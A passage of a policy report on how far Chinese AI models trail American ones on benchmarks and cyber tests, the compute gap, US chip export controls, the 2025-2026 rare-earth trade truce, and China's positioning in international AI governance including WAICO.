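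By the autumn, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and withheld it from general release. Five months later, Anthropic researchers compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) and found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

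Cyber scores may become a weaker measure of Chinese companies' abilities in future. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working attacks before releasing it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

| Source | Date | Model | Lag | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April 2026 | V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months | Standard reasoning tests |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, some not public |
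| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Index of many benchmarks |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 to 6 months (public tests), 8 to 10 (private) | 17 benchmarks |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Nine benchmarks, without the puzzles |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking only |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking only |
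| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index |

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap depends most on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* split 17 benchmarks into nine public and eight private ones, and measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that a closed model had already reached. The lag was almost twice as long on the private benchmarks. Counting only Chinese models gave much the same result from mid-2024 onwards.

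The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, or very similar tasks, more than developers of closed models do. Real work resembles a private test more than a public one, so the longer lag estimates from private tests are probably the better guide to how useful the models are.

But private tests have a bias too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and faulty hosting can lower the scores in ways testers may not notice. OpenAI also had access to some questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have made the gap look longer than it was.

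The choice of tests also affects how the measured gap changes over time. On a set of older benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek's V3 had practically caught up with GPT-4o by December 2024. OpenAI had by then released o1, its first reasoning model, but GPT-4o already scored near the maximum on those tests, so they could show little of o1's improvement.

A lag also measures only how long Chinese models took to reach levels they have already matched. If American models suddenly improve, as UK AISI observed with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the measured lag stays the same until a Chinese model matches them or enough months pass without one doing so. All these figures are based on when a model was released or announced, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. American companies could therefore be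 further ahead than the tables show, though Chinese companies have unreleased models as well.

Together, the figures suggest that by late 2026 China's best models were about three months behind on well-known tests and perhaps six to eight months behind on unfamiliar ones.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, including smuggled and rented chips, would be about 16 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total (range roughly 10 to 28 per cent). King's projection, which counts only what Chinese companies own, puts China at less than 5 per cent of the American-owned total. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters, which covered perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity at most, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in those clusters and China 15 per cent.

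The shortage shows in the size of training runs. V4-Pro's main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 but calls that figure speculative.

Less compute also means fewer experiments. A test run of 10^24 operations would take about 17 days on 2,000 of DeepSeek's H800s but less than two days on 20,000. A developer with the larger cluster can try ten times as many ideas in the same period, or test ideas at a larger scale, where the results are more reliable.

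Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that Alibaba was "stretched thin" and used most of its compute to serve customers, while OpenAI put a massive amount into next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening, regardless of the open-weight rankings.

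Serving customers is also difficult. Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription that month because it could not keep up with demand. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said a shortage of high-end compute restricted how many people could use V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned on equipment because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Yet six months earlier its president, Martin Lau, had said Tencent had enough good chips to train several more generations of models. The shortage seems to have affected large companies' services before their training.

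American companies ration their services too, so complaints about capacity don't prove that the controls caused the shortage.

Compute will matter more as people hand work to agents. Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do, but the number of chips determines how many copies can work at once. By DeepSeek's own figures, an Ascend 950DT could run about 150 agents at once, each generating 50 tokens of text a second, compared with about 360 for the rival chip in the same test. A country with a sixth of another's computing power could trail it by only three months on benchmarks and still have far fewer agents writing software or searching for security flaws.

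### What did the controls cause?

The lag in capability is surprisingly short. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute, relying only on this general progress, would need about 27 months to match its rival's current performance. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps an eleventh of the training compute.

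Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has also been surprised that closed models haven't pulled further ahead since the second half of 2025, given the differences in compute. He thinks open-weight developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models with similar scores tend to be more robust and more useful.

Efficient design explains part of the short lag, and distillation and practice on public tests may also explain part of it. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. The controls may still have had an effect, since without them China might have caught up with the United States or even overtaken it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what Chinese companies would have built with all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

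The comparison is harder still because the controls take time to affect test scores. A company first has to buy chips, install them, run experiments and train a model. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States had restricted the H800s used to train it, and Huawei's stock of foreign memory similarly delayed the effect of the memory controls. The rule on overseas rental has a grace period, so it may not affect released models until late 2027. Scores from 2026 therefore mostly reflect older, looser rules.

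The trend is hard to interpret. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and has grown since, when one might expect the stricter rule of October 2023 to start hurting Chinese AI. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank over much of the same period.

Smuggled chips may supply about a third of the computing power inside China, and rented chips abroad add more. The available evidence therefore shows only the effect of leaky controls, and watertight ones might have done much more. The smuggling is also evidence that the controls have an effect, because companies would not take such risks for chips they didn't need.

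Some companies with free access to chips also lag. Amazon can buy or make all the AI chips it can pay for, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count. The French company Mistral can also buy Nvidia's best chips and has generally trailed the leading Chinese developers. The comparison is rough because these companies may have priorities other than topping the rankings, but it shows that a company with plenty of chips can still be several months behind, so export controls aren't needed to explain a lag that long.

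Money is an alternative explanation for the gap. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, by Stanford HAI's count, which leaves out much of China's state funding. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while OpenAI's was around $13 billion. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment. Even without controls, Chinese developers would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals. But the two explanations overlap, because the controls also reduce revenue when companies without enough chips have to turn customers away.

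Talent probably explains less of the gap. The leading Chinese developer keeps changing. CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking China's most capable model in November 2025, and DeepSeek and Zhipu have each produced the leading open-weight Chinese model since. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's roughly 200 researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

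Gaps in particular skills may have their own causes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write attacks, which leaves a model trained on their outputs little to learn from.

Empirical research on the controls has mostly measured outcomes other than the quality of Chinese models. Economists including Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and did not make up for the lost customers elsewhere. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* used small training runs to test improvements in model design. Some well-known ones together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient even at that scale, so a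 developer short of chips could still discover and use them. Others helped only with much more compute. Controls should slow work on those, but small experiments can't show by how many months.

The controls have very probably reduced China's compute, which has probably made its developers' models somewhat worse and greatly reduced their capacity to serve users. The evidence doesn't support a more exact claim, such as that the controls account for four of the eight months by which CAISI estimates China lags.

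### Deny the chips or sell them?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to deny China advanced chips to preserve a lead when it matters most. In a January 2025 essay, he predicted that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get that many, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI could help build better AI. Chris McGuire and analysts at several other think tanks also favour denying China the chips, pointing to Huawei's low output.

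Even a temporary lead can be useful. Anthropic used the months after it announced Mythos Preview to let selected defenders search important software for vulnerabilities, and they found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, but that doesn't make the example wrong.

The weak point in the case for denying China advanced chips is the assumption that having more chips produces a lasting lead. American companies have had several times China's compute for years and have stayed only months ahead on most tests. Supporters can reply that AI has only recently begun to do much of the work of AI research, so past lags are a poor guide to future ones. The case for denial would look weak if Chinese models matched American ones on private tests and in everyday use, and continued to do so through 2027 or 2028, while China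 still had a small fraction of American compute.

Nvidia and some US officials, including David Sacks when he advised the White House, have argued for selling China chips that are somewhat worse than the best. They say Chinese developers would then keep writing software for CUDA, Huawei would lose customers and their feedback, and Nvidia would have more money for research. Washington could also threaten to stop the sales in a crisis.

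This policy depends on Beijing's cooperation, and since 2025 Beijing has turned away most of the chips on offer. Its defenders could say that the offer came too late, after Chinese companies had learned from the sudden ban on the H20 not to rely on American supply. A fair test would need a long period of steady sales. If Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H200s a year and still moved their software to Ascend just as fast as before, the sales would add to China's compute without making China more dependent on American chips. DeepSeek's decision to support both makes of chip suggests this could well happen.

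Others oppose strict controls because they expect them to speed up the development of Chinese substitutes and leave the United States with less influence in the long run. A buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips has to help Huawei improve, as DeepSeek now does, and customers in other countries can then use the resulting tools too. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind America's but that linking many of them together could make up for the gap.

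So far the substitutes have replaced only a small part of what the controls took away, because restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment also limit Huawei's output. If Huawei still produced only a few per cent as much as Nvidia in 2029, after years of guaranteed demand, the fear of rapid substitution would look exaggerated. Large exports of competitive Ascend systems with Chinese-made memory would make that fear more credible.

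Controls could well slow China down for several years and strengthen its chip industry after that. People who expect the decisive advances in AI within two or three years therefore tend to favour denying it advanced chips, since Huawei can't catch up by then. Those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about the chip industry China is building.

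## Chips, tariffs and rare earths in the trade negotiations

US officials used to say that they considered only security when deciding which chips China could buy. When Chinese officials asked Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, to relax the export controls in August 2023, she refused and told reporters, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." As late as June 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States was not trading chips for rare earths. A month later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia could sell the H20 in China again because "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

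The magnets were Chinese ones made with rare earths, and American carmakers had begun to run out of them.

### Rare earths and China's licences

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. Magnets of neodymium, iron and boron are the strongest on the market, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic when they get hot, as they do in an electric car's motor or a missile. Chip factories also need yttrium, another rare earth, for coatings that protect the chambers where plasma etches circuits into silicon.

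China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines over 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is especially hard to replace because the metals occur together and behave so much alike that separating them can take hundreds of rounds of chemical extraction. Carmakers can't finish a car without rare-earth magnets, even though the trade in rare earths is small. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every four hours.

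On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth metals, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and of magnets containing them. The Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce, names the final user and explains what the goods are for. A decision can take 45 working days. The requirement applies to exports to every country and is still in force.

Chinese officials can slow the trade without banning it by delaying approvals. In May 2025 China exported about three-quarters less magnet material than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

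China went much further on 9 October 2025, when it issued six notices at once. They added five more rare earths, along with processing technology and equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. The notices also applied to certain goods made outside China, using two tests:

- **Content.** A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export items such as magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For a magnet that a German factory sells for $10, one cent's worth would be enough. The equivalent American threshold is usually 25 per cent.
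- **Technology.** It would also need a licence if it had made the items with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology, whatever their content.

The second test closely resembles the foreign direct product rule, which China had long condemned as "long-arm jurisdiction".

Under the notices, the ministry would review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for either. Applications for research on AI with potential military uses would get the same review. Nvidia's AI chips have been well below 14 nanometres for years, so TSMC and its suppliers would have needed Beijing's approval for some of their materials. BIS had used a similar threshold in 2022, when it restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below.

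The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them first, so nobody knows how strictly it would have enforced them or whether it could have traced very small amounts of metal through foreign factories.

### The escalation of 2025

China had restricted mineral exports in response to chip controls before. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, germanium in infrared lenses and antimony in ammunition. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

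The 2025 round began with tariffs. On 2 April President Trump announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 34 per cent on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 per cent he had imposed earlier that year over fentanyl. Two days later, China announced its own 34 per cent tariff and export licence requirements for seven rare earths. It also banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 16 American organisations. It barred 11 others from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

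Both sides kept raising tariffs until the new American ones totalled 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. On 9 April, during this escalation, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20.

On 12 May negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut these tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove its other countermeasures. The agreement almost collapsed. On 13 May BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law. China remained slow to approve magnet exports, and in late May the US government stopped sales of chip-design software and some aircraft-engine parts to China. Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement.

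The two countries agreed in London in June that China would approve rare-earth exports faster and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. Chinese companies could buy the design software again in early July, and the assurance on the H20 came two weeks later.

Lutnick's explanation fits the timing better than the argument that sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. That argument would have applied equally in April, and the H20 was the same chip in July, but the supply of magnets had changed.

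Until 29 September, a company on the Entity List could trade through an unlisted subsidiary. That day, BIS introduced the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly (BIS 2025). If three listed firms each owned 20 per cent of a fourth company, the rule would cover it. The rule would not have applied to Honor, which Huawei had sold outright, but it covered many firms that no official had reviewed.

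China issued its six notices ten days later. Beijing presented them as normal improvements to its export control system, but they included a 50 per cent ownership rule of their own. Under it, the ministry would generally refuse licences to majority-owned affiliates of companies on its control lists. The similarity to the US rule is unlikely to be a coincidence. Trump responded on 10 October by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff from 1 November.

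### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a truce before that tariff began. The United States halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent and kept the reciprocal tariff at 10 per cent. It also suspended for a year its new port fees on Chinese ships and, most importantly for this report, the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks. According to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, the administration agreed to suspend the rule as part of the trade deal.

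China suspended its October notices and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028 and agreed to issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments to a customer, for rare earths and several other minerals. Rare-earth shipments stayed low for another year, so National Law Review was too optimistic in concluding from this that controls dating from 2023 had in effect ended.

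The suspensions have since moved to new dates:

| Measure | Suspended by | First end date | Present end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Six notices of October 2025 on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

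China also extended its suspension of restrictions on the American organisations it had listed in April 2025. The extension lasts two months from 10 November. Companies that want to deal with these organisations must still apply for permission, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Both countries kept many of their controls throughout. China kept its April 2025 licensing requirements, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that it also still prohibits exports of these minerals to American military users. The United States kept its limits on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. So far it has traded away its restrictions on the H20 and some software, as well as the affiliates rule, all of which were less than six months old when it gave them up. Trump's later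 decision on the H200 went further by relaxing older controls, but it was not among the published terms of the truce.

### Three meetings in 2026

The US position weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's tariffs, as Ma (2026) recalls in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders*. The ruling covered tariffs on China imposed under an emergency powers law. Washington then had less to offer in return for Chinese mineral licences, while China's licensing rules faced no risk of being struck down by a court.

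Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The May summit led to a Board of Trade, a standing body where officials from both countries manage trade disputes. The board did not hold its first meeting, by video, until 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Six days later, Trump credited it with bringing "greater balance" to the relationship.

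In September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. The deal would remove all the additional tariffs on more than 90 per cent of the products, leaving only the standard rate that WTO members charge each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on tariff cuts, trade, investment* (2026). Based on 2024 trade, it would cover about a fifth of US exports to China but only 7 per cent of Chinese exports to the United States. In late November the deal still had not taken effect, and China was urging the United States to finish its legal procedures.

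The truce was due to lapse on 10 November. Shortly after Xi landed in Washington, Bessent announced that the two sides had extended it to 10 January 2027. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026) judged in *Trump’s do-no-harm summit with Xi* that the summit had given the White House more time but little else. They saw few signs of progress on minerals, farm trade or technology.

BIS then extended its suspension of the affiliates rule. In its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cited its legal authority but gave no security reason for the delay. It had adopted the rule to stop listed companies from evading controls, and nothing suggests that they had stopped trying. The extension ends on the same date as the truce. If neither government acts, the rule and China's October notices will both return in January.

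China has kept some of its promises better than others. By the Shenzhen meeting, it was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

The slowness is probably deliberate. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil its promises all at once. A buyer who has just enough magnets for this quarter has to keep negotiating. American officials see the delays as a failure to honour the deal, but Beijing can point to the tariff cuts that the United States has not carried out.

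Washington has also been rebuilding its tariffs. On 25 November the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed new duties on 14 economies under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Most Chinese goods would face a 20 per cent duty, the same as the combined rate of the two emergency tariffs after Busan. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that Greer's office called this an "agreement rate" that could rise depending on the talks. Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026) reports that the duties could begin in January, the month the truce ends. Greer exempted the goods in the $30 billion deal. According to Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026), he told CNBC that the new duties would add only a few percentage points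 overall.

The proposal also affects the chip controls, because its other targets include South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union, home to companies whose memory, machines and factories the controls depend on. It also targets Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, which the November chip rule already singled out. Washington is asking these governments to help enforce controls on Nvidia's chips while proposing higher tariffs on their exports.

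Analysts expected the next extension of the truce to wait for the G20 summit in Miami, which had not taken place as of 6 December. Trump said in a television interview that he expected to see Xi there in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026).

### How the November chip rule tested the truce

BIS released the remote access rule just before Trump travelled to China, and it took effect the day he met Xi. It went much further than the affiliates rule in at least one respect, because it threatened computing power that Chinese companies were already using. The affiliates rule had provoked a sweeping response from China within ten days.

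This time China has so far not gone beyond the threat of countermeasures that Global Times reported. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls, but it also left out the truce, rare earths, farm purchases and the Nvidia scandal. The omission therefore doesn't show that Xi accepted the rule or failed to raise it. Trump said he and Xi had discussed AI and trade.

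China does not appear to have retaliated specifically for the chip rule by early December. On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, it extended its suspension of the gallium ban (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). On 1 December the commerce ministry attacked a new US advisory about the risks of doing business in China. The ministry listed export controls among its grievances and urged the United States to stop adding restrictions, but announced no restrictions of its own (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*). When a reporter asked about smuggled Nvidia chips two days later, the foreign ministry's spokesperson said only that China's position on the controls was "consistent".

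The truce doesn't prevent retaliation. On 31 July 2026, one day after a video call between the two chief trade negotiators, the United States added more than 40 Chinese organisations to a list of companies it links to forced labour. US regulators had also restricted Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories and robots. China responded on 5 August by tightening controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, suspending some work by American certification bodies, opening a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and putting several American companies on a sanctions list. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry describing these steps as restrained. That description is accurate, since several of the steps matched the American measures by sector and none affected rare earths.

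Beijing may have waited in November because it is saving its response for Miami, where threatening to let the October notices return would give it more leverage than a small sanction now. The rule's grace period for existing data centres also runs until February, so most of the damage is still to come. If Beijing is saving its response, it should ask for changes to the rule as a condition of the next extension. Alternatively, it may mind the rule less than its statements suggest, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips anyway. In that case, it will probably sign the extension without changes to the rule.

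Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who advised President Obama on China, told *The New York Times* before the Shenzhen summit that Beijing wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" (quoted in The Business Times, *AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026). Others think Beijing has gained more than stability. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had won an easing of the "technology embargo" while the United States had gained nothing strategically. Wang's assessment was fair for 2025 and early 2026, but it is harder to reconcile with the chip rule that took effect during the summit.

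### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

China also responded to the controls with a WTO complaint in December 2022, but the complaint has played almost no part in the trade negotiations. A WTO case starts with consultations, and if these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining country can ask for a panel to judge it. China does not appear to have asked for a panel in four years.

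A WTO panel would probably not help China much. WTO rules let a member take certain measures "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The United States argues that each country judges this for itself. Panels disagree, and on 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, one rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States said it would not change the tariffs. The losing side can also keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

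Even a final victory would only entitle China to retaliate, which it has already done. Its October notices also weaken its case because they restrict exports on security grounds and apply to goods made in third countries, two features of the American rules that China objects to.

The WTO worked better in an earlier dispute over rare earths. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to it about China's export quotas. They won in 2014, and China abolished the quotas the next year. China now controls these exports through licences for dual-use goods, which it can defend on security grounds, much as Washington defends its chip controls.

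The complaint does have some diplomatic use, because it lets China present itself as the defender of common rules. The commerce ministry invoked WTO rules again when it condemned the proposed tariffs in November, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

### Restraint or substitutes?

These events can be read as reassuring, because each country learned in 2025 that it and its rival can stop part of the other's industry, and both have since held back. The affiliates rule and the October notices have both been on hold for over a year. The United States gave up a control it had said it needed, and China didn't retaliate with rare earths even when the chip rule took effect during a summit in Beijing.

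The other reading is that each control gives its target a reason to do without the supplier. Chinese companies are moving to Ascend chips, and the United States has begun to fund domestic rare-earth production. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market rate. MP plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028 and raise its magnet output to 10,000 tonnes a year. The United States bought roughly 7,000 tonnes of magnets directly from China in 2024, though American companies buy many more magnets inside finished motors and electronics.

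Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths takes a long time. China reportedly cut off rare earths to Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010. Japan then invested in an Australian supplier, built up stockpiles, and designed products that needed less of the materials. More than a decade later it still got about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent, and it remained almost wholly dependent on China for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium.

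Both readings can be right, because they apply over different periods. For the next two or three years, neither country can replace what the other withholds, so both have a strong reason to renew the truce, but both are also using that time to reduce their reliance on it.

China's controls on rare-earth magnets take effect much faster than US controls on chips. A shortage of magnets closed an American car factory within about six weeks, while a shortage of chips shows up in Chinese AI models only after a year or more. This gives Beijing more leverage in a negotiation with a deadline. It may also explain why the United States suspended the affiliates rule so quickly, and why US officials now find it harder to keep chip controls out of trade talks. They have to weigh each new control against the risk that China will withhold magnets in response.

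Both sides have kept to the measures they named in the truce, but the United States still added a major chip control, and China released rare earths slowly. A clearer test of their restraint would come if China let its October notices return in January and enforced the clause on advanced chips. TSMC and the Korean memory makers would then need permission from both the United States and China to make the same product.

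## How China positions itself in international AI governance

China bargains with the United States in trade talks, but it also takes its complaint about the chip controls to other governments in international forums. There it argues more broadly that a few rich countries are keeping a useful technology from everyone else. Many developing countries share that worry, though few of them could afford many advanced chips and most were never the target of the controls.

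### The wording on barriers, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. BIS had announced its second chip rule the day before. Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative before that, so it makes more sense as a response to the first year of controls than to the new rule.

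The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) appears on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Much of it covers privacy, discrimination, ethics and human control of AI in terms that almost any government could have used. In one paragraph, however, China wrote that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

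The paragraph mentions neither chips nor the United States, but its argument is easy to extend to US chip controls. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, and nobody can develop it without chips, then a government that withholds chips from a whole country violates that right. Under this argument, it doesn't matter whether the chips will help China's army, which is Washington's concern.

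China's argument is weak where it moves from a right to develop a technology to a right to buy its parts from a particular seller. Governments routinely refuse to export goods with military uses, and China now does so with rare earths. But the United States has made China's case more persuasive by extending its rules to third countries, most broadly in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned.

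China's next proposal, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), was a General Assembly resolution that needed American consent. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. "Capacity-building" means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The resolution replaces the strong language of 2023 with a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It also encourages technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which obliges nobody to sell anything. Because the resolution excludes military uses of AI, and the American case for the controls is based on those uses, both governments could support it without giving up their positions on chips.

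China's UN resolution had more than 140 sponsors, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. In the same remarks, he attacked a proposed US rule on American investment in Chinese AI and chips.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented China's 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan asked governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help the Global South build data centres and gain access to computing power. It did not repeat the passage on exclusive groups. Washington had just told Nvidia that it could sell the H20 again, which may explain the milder tone, but a text meant to attract many governments would probably have been mild anyway. Li was blunter, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for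 a few countries and companies and naming the short supply of chips as a problem, according to Reuters.

Xi returned to the theme at the same conference a year later in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", the phrase Chinese officials had used about the chip controls in October 2022, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* presented the speech as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

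### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before that speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed in 2025. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different suppliers work together and supporting open-source software. Six post-Soviet states signed the agreement.

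Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among WAICO's 29 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal, and reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing wants to expand the membership greatly. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO can't get around the chip controls, because its signatories include no Western country and none of the governments whose companies supply the best chips, memory or lithography machines.

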